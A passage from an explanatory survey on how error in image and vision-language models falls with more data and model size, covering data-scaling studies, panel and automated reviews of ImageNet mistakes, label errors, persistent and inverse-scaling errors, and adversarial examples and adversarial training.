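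More than two-thirds of the concepts were extremely rare relative to the size of the collections. The same concepts tended to be rare across collections, although different teams had gathered and filtered the data in different ways. More web pages of the same sort would therefore mostly add examples of concepts that are already common.

To test performance on rare concepts directly, the team collected 130,000 images of 290 of the rarest, including eggnog, the worm snake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on these images than on ImageNet, by up to 20 percentage points. Among the larger models, though, each extra point of ImageNet accuracy was associated with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap was smaller for better models. This gives some support to the view that errors on rare inputs are temporary.

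### From 1 billion to 100 billion pairs

In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind extended the measurement to 100 billion image-text pairs from the web, ten times the size of the largest such dataset previously reported. They removed harmful images, personal information, and images that also appeared in any of more than 90 common tests, but did not filter for quality or language. They randomly sampled 1% and 10% of the pairs to make smaller datasets of 1 billion and 10 billion.

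They trained models similar to CLIP in three sizes on each dataset. The table gives error rates for the largest, which had about 600 million parameters. Dollar Street is a collection of photographs of household items from homes around the world at different income levels.

| Test | 1 billion pairs | 10 billion pairs | 100 billion pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, zero-shot | 29.6% | 25.6% | 24.9% |
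| CIFAR-100, zero-shot | 23.5% | 19.8% | 21.4% |
| Bird species, from ten labelled examples of each | 41.6% | 39.1% | 36.3% |
| Famous landmarks, zero-shot | 48.1% | 40.1% | 38.8% |
| Naming objects in Dollar Street, zero-shot | 50.0% | 48.6% | 47.4% |
| Locating Dollar Street photographs, from ten labelled examples of each place | 64.6% | 59.1% | 53.7% |

If error followed a power law with no floor, the exponent for a tenfold increase in data would be the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the old error to the new. For ImageNet, this gives about 0.06 for the first increase and 0.01 for the second. For locating Dollar Street photographs, it gives about 0.04 both times. At ImageNet's second exponent, halving the error would take around 10^25 times the data. At the Dollar Street exponent, it would take about 17 million times. Neither figure is a forecast, because each exponent comes from only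 two training runs. All these exponents are far below the 0.3 that Hestness and colleagues measured for ImageNet, in experiments where the network could grow with the data.

#### Fresh pairs against repeated pairs

Part of the explanation is that Wang and colleagues kept the amount of computation equal. Every network processed 100 billion pairs during training, which meant 100 passes through the smallest dataset, ten through the middle one and one through the largest. The small final gain on ImageNet therefore means that going over 10 billion pairs ten times was nearly as good there as using 100 billion different pairs. More data could still help if the amount of computation grew as well. Longer training lowered error on all the tasks whose curves the team plotted.

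The paper also reports a "limit" for each dataset, an estimate of the error after endless further training on that same dataset. To calculate it, the team measured error at nine points during training and fitted a power law plus a floor against the number of pairs processed so far, including repeats. From the smallest dataset to the largest, the limits were 26.7%, 24.5% and 23.3% for ImageNet, and 61.0%, 56.4% and 52.5% for locating Dollar Street photographs. Because the limits fell as the dataset grew, they are not a minimum error that would remain however much data was added.

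On ImageNet, the estimated error limit for 10 billion pairs (24.5%) is slightly below the error that the network trained on 100 billion pairs reached (24.9%), so a team with only the smaller dataset could catch up by training for longer. On the location test, the estimated limit for 10 billion pairs (56.4%) is above the error reached with 100 billion (53.7%), so no amount of repeated training on the smaller dataset would close the gap.

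The run on 100 billion pairs repeated none of them, so it comes closest to an ordinary learning curve, with data and computation growing together. On ImageNet, its error above the fitted floor of 23.3% fell with an exponent of 0.52. But the network stayed the same size throughout, and the speech experiments at Baidu had shown that a fixed network size alone can make error level off. Wang and colleagues argue that network size was not the bottleneck, because a network that was too small should do worst on rare cultural concepts, and error on those kept falling. This evidence is reasonable but indirect, and the team lacked the resources to work out how error depends on data, network size and computation together.

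#### How firm is the levelling off?

Error on ImageNet levels off less clearly for other network sizes. In the middle-sized network, it fell from 31.2% to 29.7% and then to 28.5%, so the second tenfold increase in data helped almost as much as the first. The evidence for saturation is stronger across all fifteen conventional tests. Between 10 billion and 100 billion pairs, the largest network's error fell on nine tests and rose on six. The team found no significant difference overall (p = 0.9). They also built their middle-sized image networks into PaliGemma, a model that answers questions about pictures, and again found no consistent benefit from more pairs.

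The largest network improved on all six tests of cultural diversity, and the overall difference was significant (p = 0.002). Most of the improvement was in identifying where a photograph came from. Error in naming objects fell by only 1.2 percentage points on Dollar Street photographs, and from 4.9% to 4.8% on GeoDE, another set of everyday objects from different parts of the world. So the networks learned more from the extra pairs about regional differences in appearance than about recognising ordinary objects. The location test must have a Bayes error well above zero, because many household objects look much the same everywhere.

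Rare languages also gained more than common ones. Bengali accounts for 0.11% of the dataset. When the largest network matched images to Bengali captions, its error fell from 88.2% to 61.2% and then to 56.7%. With German captions, its error fell from 29.2% to 22.8% and then to 21.9%. This fits the long-tail account of learning curves, in which gains on common inputs run out first and later progress comes from rare ones. But the Bengali error also fell much less in the second step than in the first.

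Changing the mix of languages brought some of the same benefit without any new pairs. Seven rare languages each made up less than 0.3% of the data, and the team raised each one's share of what the network trained on to 1%. Error fell substantially on those languages and rose slightly on common ones.

### A curve with no visible floor

A more recent experiment appears to contradict the finding of saturation. In *TuringViT*, Chen, Chen, Xin and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese electric carmaker XPeng trained an image-text model on 20 million, 100 million and 850 million carefully selected and rewritten pairs. Error fell with each increase on six zero-shot tests, five of them ImageNet or variants of it, and the researchers report no clear sign of saturation.

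The two results are compatible because they cover different ranges of dataset size. XPeng's largest dataset was smaller than Google's smallest. XPeng also went through each dataset ten times, so its computation grew about 42-fold along with the data, whereas Google held computation fixed. The extra computation would probably have lowered the error somewhat even without new pairs.

XPeng's curve was not especially steep either. ImageNet error fell from 19.9% with 20 million pairs to 16.8% with 850 million, the latter measured before a final stage of training that added video. If there is no floor, the exponent is about 0.05, close to the 0.06 that Google's largest network showed between 1 billion and 10 billion pairs. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because earlier networks got them wrong, the same calculation gives about 0.09. These figures are rough because the two XPeng models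 may have differed in other details of their training. But they suggest that "no saturation" in one paper and "diminishing returns" in another describe similarly slow declines in error.

The XPeng dataset sizes also leave out a lot of data that the networks learned from indirectly. Chen and colleagues first trained the image network to reproduce the internal features of an existing model, EVA02-CLIP-E, and initialized the text network with the weights of that model's text network. Other models wrote the new captions. All of these existing models had learned from large datasets that the 850 million pairs do not include.

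### Selecting better data

XPeng's team separately tested how they prepared the data. Trained on 25 million unaltered image-caption pairs from the web, the model had an ImageNet error of 43.4%. Writing new captions for the same images reduced the error to 35.2%, and letting images keep their own shapes and resolutions reduced it to 22.7%. This second drop was the largest, but it came from changing how the network received the same images. Random alterations to the training images lowered the error to 21.3%. Removing 5 million poor pairs then lowered it to 19.9%, even though the model had less data and less training.

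New captions therefore lowered ImageNet error by 8 percentage points, while the later 42-fold increase in data lowered it by about 3. This comparison overstates the captions' advantage, because error is easier to reduce when it starts higher. The team enlarged only the curated dataset, so we can't tell from their results whether curation makes the error curve steeper or just moves it down.

Data pruning means discarding the less informative part of a dataset before training. In 2022 Ben Sorscher and colleagues argued that, with a good enough way of ranking examples, pruning could make error fall faster than a power law.

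The day-and-night example from learning theory shows how this could work. Only the brightest "night" and the darkest "day" matter, so a learner with 1,000 readings could throw away the other 998 without any loss. Error falls extremely fast with the number of examples kept, but it still falls as 1/n with the number collected. Pruning saves training time in this example, but it can't add cases that nobody collected.

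The ranking also has to suit the eventual task. Wang and colleagues tested a simpler kind of selection on a large scale, using CLIP to score how well each image matched its text and keeping the 5 billion highest-scoring English pairs. They trained the same network on these pairs and on 5 billion English pairs chosen without regard to quality. The filtered pairs gave lower error on ImageNet and similar tests, but higher error on others, particularly those that measure cultural diversity. A filter based on a different model, trained on multilingual web data, had the same drawback. This is likely because such filters keep pairs that resemble what the scoring model already handles well, and so discard some of the long tail.

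Neither this test nor XPeng's removal of 5 million pairs settles whether pruning can beat a power law. The filter in this test scored pairs by how well image and text matched, not by how much a network could learn from them, and XPeng's team tried only one dataset size. But Google's result affects how far XPeng's curve can be trusted as a guide to data in general. Selection can lower error on tests derived from ImageNet while raising it on other tests, and Chen and colleagues did not report results on Dollar Street or similar collections.

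Their own comparisons show that training on fewer pairs can increase errors on some kinds of images. XPeng's larger model had a slightly lower average error across the six tests than SigLIP2, a Google model trained on 10 billion pairs. But it did worse on ObjectNet, which shows household objects from odd angles and in unusual places. Its error there was 18.9%, compared with 15.6% for SigLIP2. It also did slightly worse on artistic renditions and sketches. Chen and colleagues think this is because their 850 million pairs included relatively few images of those kinds.

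## Inspections of the errors that remain

Someone has to look at the images to find out what kinds of mistakes make up the error rate on a learning curve. A network's correct answer counts as an error if the test's labels omit it, and it adds as much to the error rate as calling a lump of dough a jigsaw puzzle, though only the dough mistake is a failure on something people find easy.

### A panel reviews 676 mistakes

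Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, examined every apparent mistake that one large network made on 20,000 ImageNet validation images. The network had 3 billion parameters and was trained first on Google's JFT-3B image collection and then on ImageNet. A panel of experts had earlier replaced each image's single label with a list of acceptable classes, so naming any of the objects in a picture counted as correct. By those lists, 676 of the network's answers were wrong, an error rate of 3.7% when averaged over classes.

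A panel of five first reviewed 221 answers that no expert had judged, because no earlier network had given them for the same image. The reviewers saw the picture, the network's answer and its score for that answer, and the classes that earlier experts had accepted or rejected. They could also look through other validation images of a class to see how broadly ImageNet uses the name. They discussed every disagreement, then voted. In one photograph, the network had answered "taxi" for a car whose only taxi-like feature was its yellow paint. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, found pictures of the city's taxis online, and saw that the model and licence plate matched, so the network was right.

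The panel accepted the network's answer or faulted the label in 140 of the 221 cases. It then reviewed the other 536 answers that had been counted as mistakes and reversed more than 150 further verdicts, many of them made by the earlier experts. In all, 298 of the 676 supposed mistakes (44%) were not clear mistakes. These corrections alone lowered the network's measured error rate from 3.7% to 2.1%.

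The panel sorted the 378 mistakes that were left into four kinds.

| Kind of mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confusing two similar classes | 64.0% | "Sundial" for a wall clock |
| Naming a class that resembles an object outside the 1,000 classes | 14.3% | "Hamster" for a chinchilla |
| Naming something that the surroundings suggest | 13.8% | "Desktop computer" for a desk with a monitor and mouse |
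| Missing an unusual example of a class | 7.9% | "Hamper" for a stove |

A shortcut feature would produce errors of the third kind. Errors of the first kind are the most common, but most of the confused pairs of classes turned up only once or twice, so extra training images for a handful of classes would not remove many mistakes. That fits the long-tail account of why error falls slowly.

The panel called a mistake "major" if a person who understood the class definitions would find the answer obviously wrong. About 41% of the remaining mistakes were major, and they occurred on 155 images, or roughly one in 130. Major mistakes were therefore rare on this test and made up less than half of the apparent error.

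#### A better network and a human labeller

The panel then reviewed a more accurate network, Greedy Soups, in the same way. Greedy Soups corrected 209 of the first network's mistakes, but before the review it also appeared to make 170 mistakes on images the first network had got right. After the review it had 249 mistakes, about 36% of them major. That share is slightly lower than the first network's, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Vasudevan and colleagues found no statistical evidence that stronger networks fix the obvious mistakes first.

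Five people had labelled 1,000 of the images for an earlier study. The best of them had an error rate of 2.6% on these images, compared with 1.4% for the network Greedy Soups. Nearly all of the difference came from animals and other organisms, where the person's error rate was 4.6% and the network's was 1.6%. On objects, the person's error rate was 1.0% and the network's was 1.2%, a difference of fewer than two images.

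The review may have somewhat favored the networks. The reviewers knew the network's answer and how highly it had scored that answer. They also reviewed only images where the network's answer differed from the label, so they never saw those where the network had reproduced a wrong label. As a result, the corrections could lower the measured error but not raise it.

Vasudevan and colleagues also looked for mistakes that different networks share. They ran three more networks on the 155 images with major mistakes and kept the 68 images on which at least three of the four networks made a major mistake. They believe a future system could get all 68 right, because the answers are clear and they tried to list every acceptable class. A strong network that was not used to choose the images got 42 right. Some of that success is to be expected, because the images were selected for other networks' failures.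 Even much older and weaker networks got between 10 and 25 right.

### Sorting the errors of 962 models

A panel of experts cannot review hundreds of networks, so Peychev, Müller and colleagues turned the panel's categories into rules that a computer could apply, and used them to classify the errors of 962 models (*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, 2023).

Their program checks for the most harmless explanation of each mistake first. It accepts an answer if the two class names overlap, such as "tusker" for an African elephant, or if the object named also appears in the picture, such as a barn behind an ox. It then checks whether the answer and the label belong to the same one of 161 groups of similar classes. The team drew up these groups by asking which classes an untrained person could reasonably confuse.

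If the classes are not in the same group, the picture may show something that ImageNet has no class for. The program looks up the ten most similar training images. If any of them belongs to the same group as the network's answer, the picture probably contains something from that group. A second model then compares the picture with a list of names from inside and outside ImageNet. If the best match is a name from outside ImageNet, the program counts the mistake as a near miss on an unlisted object. One photograph labelled "coral reef" shows two butterflyfish, which are not among the 1,000 classes, and the network answered with the name of another reef fish.

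The last two rules cover unusual examples of a class and objects that often appear alongside the one in the picture. Any mistake that fits none of the rules counts as a severe failure. Because each mistake gets the mildest description that fits, the count of severe failures is probably conservative.

Missing labels alone accounted for up to 60% of a model's apparent top-1 errors. The share of severe failures fell as accuracy rose, and it fell faster for models trained on larger collections. Among models with the same accuracy, those trained on more data made less severe mistakes. More data therefore seems to change the kind of error as well as the amount. However, this was not a controlled experiment, and models trained on billions of images differ from the others in more than their data.

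The result seems to conflict with the panel's review, which did not find that stronger networks fix obvious mistakes first. But the panel compared only two networks, both very accurate, and the small difference it saw was in the same direction. The studies also measure different things, since the panel judged how obvious a mistake was to a person, while the program finds mistakes that its rules can't explain.

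### What wrong labels do to an error floor

In 2021, Curtis Northcutt and colleagues audited the labels of ten widely used datasets, including ImageNet. According to Peychev and colleagues, Northcutt's team used an algorithm to pick out suspicious labels and then had online workers check them. The team estimated that over 5.8% of ImageNet's validation labels were wrong. Workers who see only flagged images miss any wrong label that the algorithm did not flag, which may be one reason Volkov and colleagues later arrived at about 12%.

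By that count, a system that always gave the true answer would have a measured error of about 12%, but EVA-02's is only 8.7%. If the count is right, EVA-02 must give the same wrong answer as the label on at least 3.3% of images, or more than a quarter of the mislabelled ones. Peychev and colleagues likewise note that the most accurate models have learned to exploit biases in the labels. Low error on ImageNet therefore comes partly from predicting the labellers' mistakes.

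ImageNet's labels are also inconsistent. Vasudevan and colleagues report that 797 validation images have exact copies in the training set, and that every copy has a different label. A system that had memorised the training labels perfectly would get all 797 wrong, an error of 1.6% on the full validation set. In some cases both labels may be acceptable, because the picture contains two objects.

An error floor of a few percentage points on a test like this is thus weak evidence about perception. In the panel's study, about 1.6 points of the 3.7% error came from the labels.

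The part of the measured error that comes from the labels changes as networks improve, because they give correct answers that nobody has yet added to the lists of accepted answers. When the panel reviewed 198 new answers from Greedy Soups, 82 were correct and another 10 were on images with problematic labels. A test with a fixed answer key can therefore understate the progress of the best systems in particular.

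Correcting the labels lowered GPT-5.4's ImageNet error by only about five points, so wrong labels probably account for a minor part of much higher error limits, such as the 23.3% estimated for Google's largest image-text network.

### Questions that stay wrong as models grow

Answering questions about a picture can be much harder for vision-language models than naming an object. In *Not All Error Yields to Scale*, Zhao, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested 26 open models from the InternVL and QwenVL families on four sets of multiple-choice questions about high-resolution images. Many of the questions depend on small details in crowded scenes.

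The team varied two things. One was the size of the language model inside each system, from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The other was the resolution of the image, which affects how many visual tokens the language model receives. A visual token is a list of numbers that stands for a small part of the picture. They then fitted this formula:

error = floor + A/N^α + B/R^β

N is the number of parameters in the language model, and R is the number of visual tokens. The other letters are constants estimated from the results. The floor is the error that would remain if both N and R grew without limit.

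Two of their findings seem at first to conflict. The team tracked each question across all the sizes and resolutions in one series of models, and called each of these records a trajectory. In 30.7% of the 19,890 trajectories, average accuracy was below 20%. Yet when they fitted the formula to groups of perception questions, 18 of the 25 curves (72%) had a floor of 1% or less.

The first figure describes answers the models gave, while the second describes where curves, each averaged over many questions, would end in the limit. A curve can be heading for zero and still be far from it. For the InternVL2.5 series on perception questions from the MME-RealWorld test, the fitted floor is 0.1%, the lowest value the fitting procedure allowed. But the scaling exponent for model size is only 0.068, so halving the part of the error that depends on model size would require a model about 27,000 times larger.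 For the largest model in the series, which has 38 billion parameters, that would mean about a quadrillion parameters.

The fitted floors are also unreliable. For the InternVL3.5 series on the TreeBench test, the 95% range for the floor runs from 0.1% to 56%. On all the MME-RealWorld questions together, the fitted floor is higher for newer series, rising from 0.1% for InternVL2.5 to 36% for InternVL3 and 46% for InternVL3.5. All three series answered the same questions, so these floors cannot all be the Bayes error. As with the learning curves for training data, a formula can fit the measured points well without reliably predicting where error will level off.

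Average accuracy over a trajectory can be low even if the largest models did well, but in most cases they did little better than the smaller ones. Zhao and colleagues examined 5,392 of the low-accuracy trajectories in more detail. With the largest models and the most visual tokens, 85% were still below 20% accuracy, and fewer than 7% had reached 50%.

#### Detail that never reached the model

Some of the error came from the images rather than the models. At the lowest setting, the longer side of each image was 224 pixels. A small sign may disappear at that size, which raises the Bayes error.

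In a controlled test of this effect, the team gave one InternVL model with 8 billion parameters more visual tokens for answering questions about tiny details. With the original pictures, accuracy rose from 53% to 84%. When they first shrank the pictures to 224 pixels and then enlarged them again, the same increase raised accuracy only from 46% to 53%. The model and its training data stayed the same, so more detailed input removed many errors that extra training examples might not have fixed.

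#### Training data and wrong answers

Zhao and colleagues did not deliberately vary the training data, so their experiment can't show whether more data would fix the persistent errors. It doesn't isolate the effect of model size either, because larger models in a series may also differ in their training data and in the part that processes images.

Their analysis of the persistent questions also doesn't check whether the reference answers are right. They removed 12 questions with inconsistent prompts or options, but a consistent question can still have the wrong answer recorded. To confirm that the low accuracy was not due to chance, they selected persistent questions using half of the settings and measured accuracy on the other half, where it was between 7% and 9%, depending on the series. Independent random guesses would be more accurate than that even on a question with eleven options,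 the most any question had.

The models in a series must therefore have kept missing the recorded answer systematically. This could result from a misleading option, a shared tendency to pick the same option when unsure, or an error in the recorded answer. About 18% of the questions were missed by all five series, and an audit could usefully begin with those.

It is also unclear how many of these questions people would find easy. The title of the MME-RealWorld paper describes the benchmark's scenes as "difficult for humans". Fitted floors were lowest for reading text, averaging 0.1%, and the highest single floor was 78%, for reasoning about aerial and satellite scenes. Without human scores on the same questions, persistent errors on satellite images are poor evidence that machines fail where people succeed.

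### When the larger model does worse

The more accurate network in the panel's study fixed many mistakes but introduced new ones. In *On the Limits of Scale*, Saxena, Suglia and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in vision-language models. They gave 29,386 questions from eight tests to 19 open models in four families. The tests divide their questions into subtasks, such as fitting jigsaw pieces or answering organic chemistry problems about a diagram.

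For each subtask, the team compared every pair of models in a family. They recorded a case of inverse scaling if the subtask had at least 20 questions and the smaller model got at least five more right than the larger one. They found 375 cases in 10,434 comparisons, or 3.6%. The larger model was ahead in about three-quarters of all comparisons.

One of the clearest cases was the jigsaw subtask, where the Molmo 2 model with 4 billion parameters got 79% of the questions right and the one with 8 billion got 59%. In the Qwen3-VL family, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 84% and one with 30 billion scored 60%. But the 30-billion model is a mixture of experts that uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for any one input, so whether it counts as larger depends on whether we compare total parameters or those used per input. Excluding all mixture-of-experts models left 193 cases.

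Many of the weaker cases may be due to chance. If two equally good models disagreed on 40 questions, each equally likely to be right, the smaller one would lead by five or more about a fifth of the time. Saxena and colleagues used the same data to select and test their 375 cases, and only 133 had a p-value below 0.05, before any correction for the thousands of comparisons. They call these p-values exploratory. The 13 subtasks that produced cases in at least three of the four model families are better evidence, although a family counted if it had just one qualifying pair of models.

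The effect also occurs mostly between neighbouring model sizes. There were only nine cases in 666 comparisons between the smallest and largest models in a family, excluding Molmo 2, which has only two sizes. Accuracy on a subtask often falls and then rises again as models grow, so a dip between neighbouring sizes does not mean that the largest model will do badly. When the models were asked to reason step by step, only 96 of the 375 cases still met the threshold, partly because the smaller models often got worse.

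Unlike Zhao and colleagues, this team checked for wrong reference answers. Three of the researchers examined 127 questions that a smaller model had got right and a larger one wrong. They attributed 84.3% to genuine errors by the larger model and 15.7% to bad annotation or ambiguity. Their automatic judge, GPT-5.4, flagged only 2.6% of the full sample of 1,300 questions, so an automatic audit could miss many faulty ones.

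The 15.7% is well below the 44% that the ImageNet panel found. One likely reason is that the team chose only questions to which a smaller model had already given the reference answer, which makes those answers less likely to be wrong.

Saxena and colleagues did not vary training data either. The 375 cases show that a newer or larger model can be worse at a particular task, but they don't identify size as the cause, because models in the same family can also differ in their image-processing part, training data and fine-tuning.

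### One-sentence descriptions of a scene

In *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026) report a much more favourable result for recent models. They compared nine systems from 2017 to 2025 on 200 pictures. Half came from MS-COCO, a standard collection of mostly simple scenes, and half were film frames showing complex social behaviour.

Each system described every picture in one sentence, and so did 20 people. Another 50 people voted for the best human description of each picture, which became the reference. To score the other descriptions, the researchers turned each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how close that list was to the reference's list.

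On the film frames, the four older systems scored below the lowest-ranked human descriptions. One frame shows a boy yelping as a nurse gives him an injection. The 2017 system described it as "A young boy wearing a baseball hat and a man." The five newer systems, which include GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, scored close to the top-ranked people on both sets of pictures. They also did well on 100 pictures that had never been online, so familiarity with famous films is unlikely to explain the result.

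The researchers then looked for four kinds of error in the systems' descriptions of film frames: failing to notice an object, misnaming it, inventing one, and recognising an object but leaving it out. All four were common in the descriptions from older systems and rare in those from the newest systems.

This test measures whether a system identifies the main point of a scene. An overlooked object counted only if the reference sentence mentioned it, so missing a background sign would rarely matter. The method also changed over the decade. For older systems, the researchers inspected the output of the object detector. For newer ones, whose workings are secret, they asked follow-up questions when a description differed from the human ones. The scoring relied on models from the GPT and Gemini families, which were also being tested, and the researchers checked those scores against human ratings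 only for three older systems.

These results are compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues, because a system can describe a street scene well and still misread a distant number plate. Zhao and colleagues also tested different models, all of them open, while the five newer systems here are all commercial ones from OpenAI and Google.

None of the three 2026 studies tested a Claude model, an OpenAI model newer than GPT-5.1, or a Google model newer than Gemini 3. Saxena and colleagues used GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 only to judge other models' mistakes. The persistent errors in open models may therefore be smaller or larger in the strongest current systems.

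Murlidaran and Eckstein found one difference between systems and people that had not disappeared. They covered about a third of each picture with a black mask, in three positions, and measured how much each mask changed the descriptions that people and systems gave. They recorded a "spatial dependence error" when a system's pattern of changes matched the human pattern much less closely than people's patterns matched each other. Over the years, these errors became less common on the film frames but stayed about as common on MS-COCO.

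Such a mismatch is not an error in the usual sense, because the description of the full picture may still be good. Each comparison uses only three mask positions, so the result for any single picture is unreliable. Still, the overall pattern suggests that a system can give much the same answer as a person while relying on different parts of the image.

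## Experiments with adversarially altered images

Adversarial examples test more directly than masking whether a network and a person rely on different information. Researchers search for a small change that makes the network misclassify an image, although people still see the same object. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) found a tiny change to a photograph of a panda that led a network to call it an indri, a kind of lemur, in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*.

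An attack of this kind uses the network's internal calculations to choose which way to shift each pixel, and the test limits the size of the shift. The usual limit for each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255, is 8 steps for CIFAR-10 and 4 for ImageNet. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after an attack within the limit. No practical attack is certain to find every error, so, apart from chance variation, measured robust accuracy can be too high but not too low.

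### Training on the worst permitted change

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, in which the network learns from altered images paired with their original labels. Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters θ to reduce its average loss L, a number that measures how badly its scores f_θ(x) for an image x fit the label y. Adversarial training reduces the average of the worst loss within reach of each image:

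minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in S of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

S is the set of permitted changes, and δ is one of them. In practice, the training procedure attacks each image in about ten small steps, adjusts the parameters so that the altered image gets its original label, and then repeats the attack on the adjusted network. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that each round takes about nine times as much computation as a round of ordinary training.

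Like images with conflicting cues, the altered images count against any rule that relies on a cue which a small change can reverse.

### Why a low error rate leaves errors nearby

In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used an artificial task to test whether adversarial examples require a flaw in the network's design. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network has to classify the point by which sphere it is on. Each point belongs to only one sphere, so the Bayes error is zero.

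A network trained on 50 million points made no mistakes on 20 million new ones, but a deliberate search still found mistakes on the spheres. The nearest mistake to a random point on the inner sphere was 0.18 away on average, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

Gilmer and colleagues proved that any classifier with a small error rate on this task must have errors close to most points. If it errs on a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n. Here Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. In 500 dimensions, the limit is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.21 for one in a million. The networks they trained came close to these limits.

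Nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, wherever we place the poles. A patch of errors around one pole has to extend almost to the equator to cover even 1% of the surface, so its edge is close to most points.

#### From spheres to noisy images

Ford and colleagues applied similar geometry to images with random noise. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, one for each of three colours at each of 32 by 32 pixels. Adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number moves the image a total distance of about σ√3,072, or 55σ, but typically shifts it by only about σ along any given direction.

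Suppose that all the errors near the image lie beyond a flat boundary. Whether the noise carries a copy across depends only on the shift perpendicular to the boundary. If a noisy copy is an error with probability μ, the boundary is at a distance of −σΦ⁻¹(μ) from the original image.

| Error rate in noise | Distance to the boundary | How many times shorter than the typical noise |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3σ | 43 |
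| 1% | 2.3σ | 24 |
| One in a million | 4.8σ | 12 |
| One in a billion | 6.0σ | 9 |

Reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million, a 10,000-fold improvement, therefore only about doubles the distance.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality shows that, for a given error rate on noisy images, a flat boundary gives the largest possible median distance from a noisy image to the nearest error. A network's real boundaries are not flat, so their median distance is the same or smaller.

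Several assumptions limit this result. μ is the error rate on noisy copies of one image, not on clean photographs. The guarantee applies to the median noisy copy, and the distance from the clean original is exact only when the boundary is flat. Distance means the combined size of all the changes, not the largest change to any one pixel value. The noise must also leave the right answer unchanged.

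Ford and colleagues tested the flat-boundary prediction on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For most images, the nearest error they could find was about as far from the clean original as predicted. The adversarially trained network departed most from the prediction, with errors somewhat farther away. One handwritten-digit network was a clear exception, because adversarial training had made it resist small changes without improving its accuracy in noise.

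Eliminating errors on noisy images is hard in itself. Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with noise of width 0.15, on a scale where each colour value runs from 0 to 1. The network classified 99.9% of its noisy training images correctly but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

#### Can more data remove the nearby errors?

More data can drive errors to zero on the spheres task. Gilmer and colleagues designed a second network whose boundary is always an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, which suits the problem. With unlimited fresh training points, this network reached a perfect solution with no adversarial examples. When trained on a million points, it made no mistakes in 20 million tests, but most of the 500 numbers that set the ellipsoid's shape were outside the range needed for a perfect solution. Their errors cancelled out on random points, but a deliberate search could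 find points where they did not.

Real images do not spread evenly over a sphere. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 account of deep learning theory, concludes that spherical geometry alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples.

In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) studied a controlled visual task with nearly unlimited training data. The network's ordinary test errors were on images close to the true boundary between the classes, which people also found harder. Adversarial errors occurred almost everywhere, and many were obvious mistakes. When the researchers restricted the attack to images that the task could produce, about 90% of the adversarial errors disappeared, and the rest resembled the difficult test cases. Most of the obvious mistakes were therefore on images that the task would never produce, so more training examples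 from the task could not have corrected them directly. Training with random noise removed many of them.

The theorem about noisy images applies to people as well as networks, since it assumes nothing about how the classifier works. If a person misreads 1% of the noisy copies of an image, most of those copies must be close to one that the person would misread. Either people make far fewer errors in this kind of noise, or they have nearby errors that nobody has found because an attacker cannot inspect a person's brain as closely as a network.

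### How far adversarial training can go

Adding ordinary training data seems to improve models' resistance to altered images only slowly. Zimmerli (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, compared 36 vision models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. A tenfold increase in data reduced the success rate of attacks by 3.2% on average, while a tenfold increase in model size reduced it by 13.4%. But the attacks included masks, blurring and changes of artistic style, and none used a model's internal calculations. The models also differed in how they were trained, so these averages don't isolate the effect of data.

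Bartoldson and colleagues, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in the United States, measured how adversarial training itself improves with scale. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so they used image generators to make many more. They trained eight sizes of network, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images. Seven generator settings provided images of different quality. In its simplest form, the formula they fitted to the results was:

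loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is again the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is the floor of the loss, which combines performance on clean and altered images. The team let B and E vary with the quality of the synthetic images and found that E was lower when the images were better. Part of the floor for any real generator therefore came from the generator's own imperfections.

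They used the fitted formula to choose settings for a larger network and trained it on 500 million samples, drawn from 300 million different synthetic images and some real ones. Its accuracy on adversarially altered images was 73.71%, compared with 71.07% for the previous best. On unaltered images it was 93.68%, so the attack raised the error rate from about 6% to 26%.

Even with perfect synthetic images and unlimited computation, the formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Training the 73.71% network took a little over 10^21 operations, so the estimate extrapolates the curve by almost nine orders of magnitude.

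Extrapolating that far is risky, as the widely varying floors in Zhao and colleagues' study of vision-language models showed. The formula also describes only one family of networks and one training method. Bartoldson and colleagues treat the 10^30 figure as a reason to look for more efficient methods and better network designs, not as a target.

#### Altered images that no longer fit their labels

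To find out why accuracy might level off near 90%, three members of the team classified the 2,629 altered test images that their best network had got wrong. They were right about 64% of the time on average. Assuming they would have classified the other 7,371 altered images correctly, their accuracy over the whole test would be 90.46%. All three did much better on the unaltered versions of the same images, so the alterations had misled them too.

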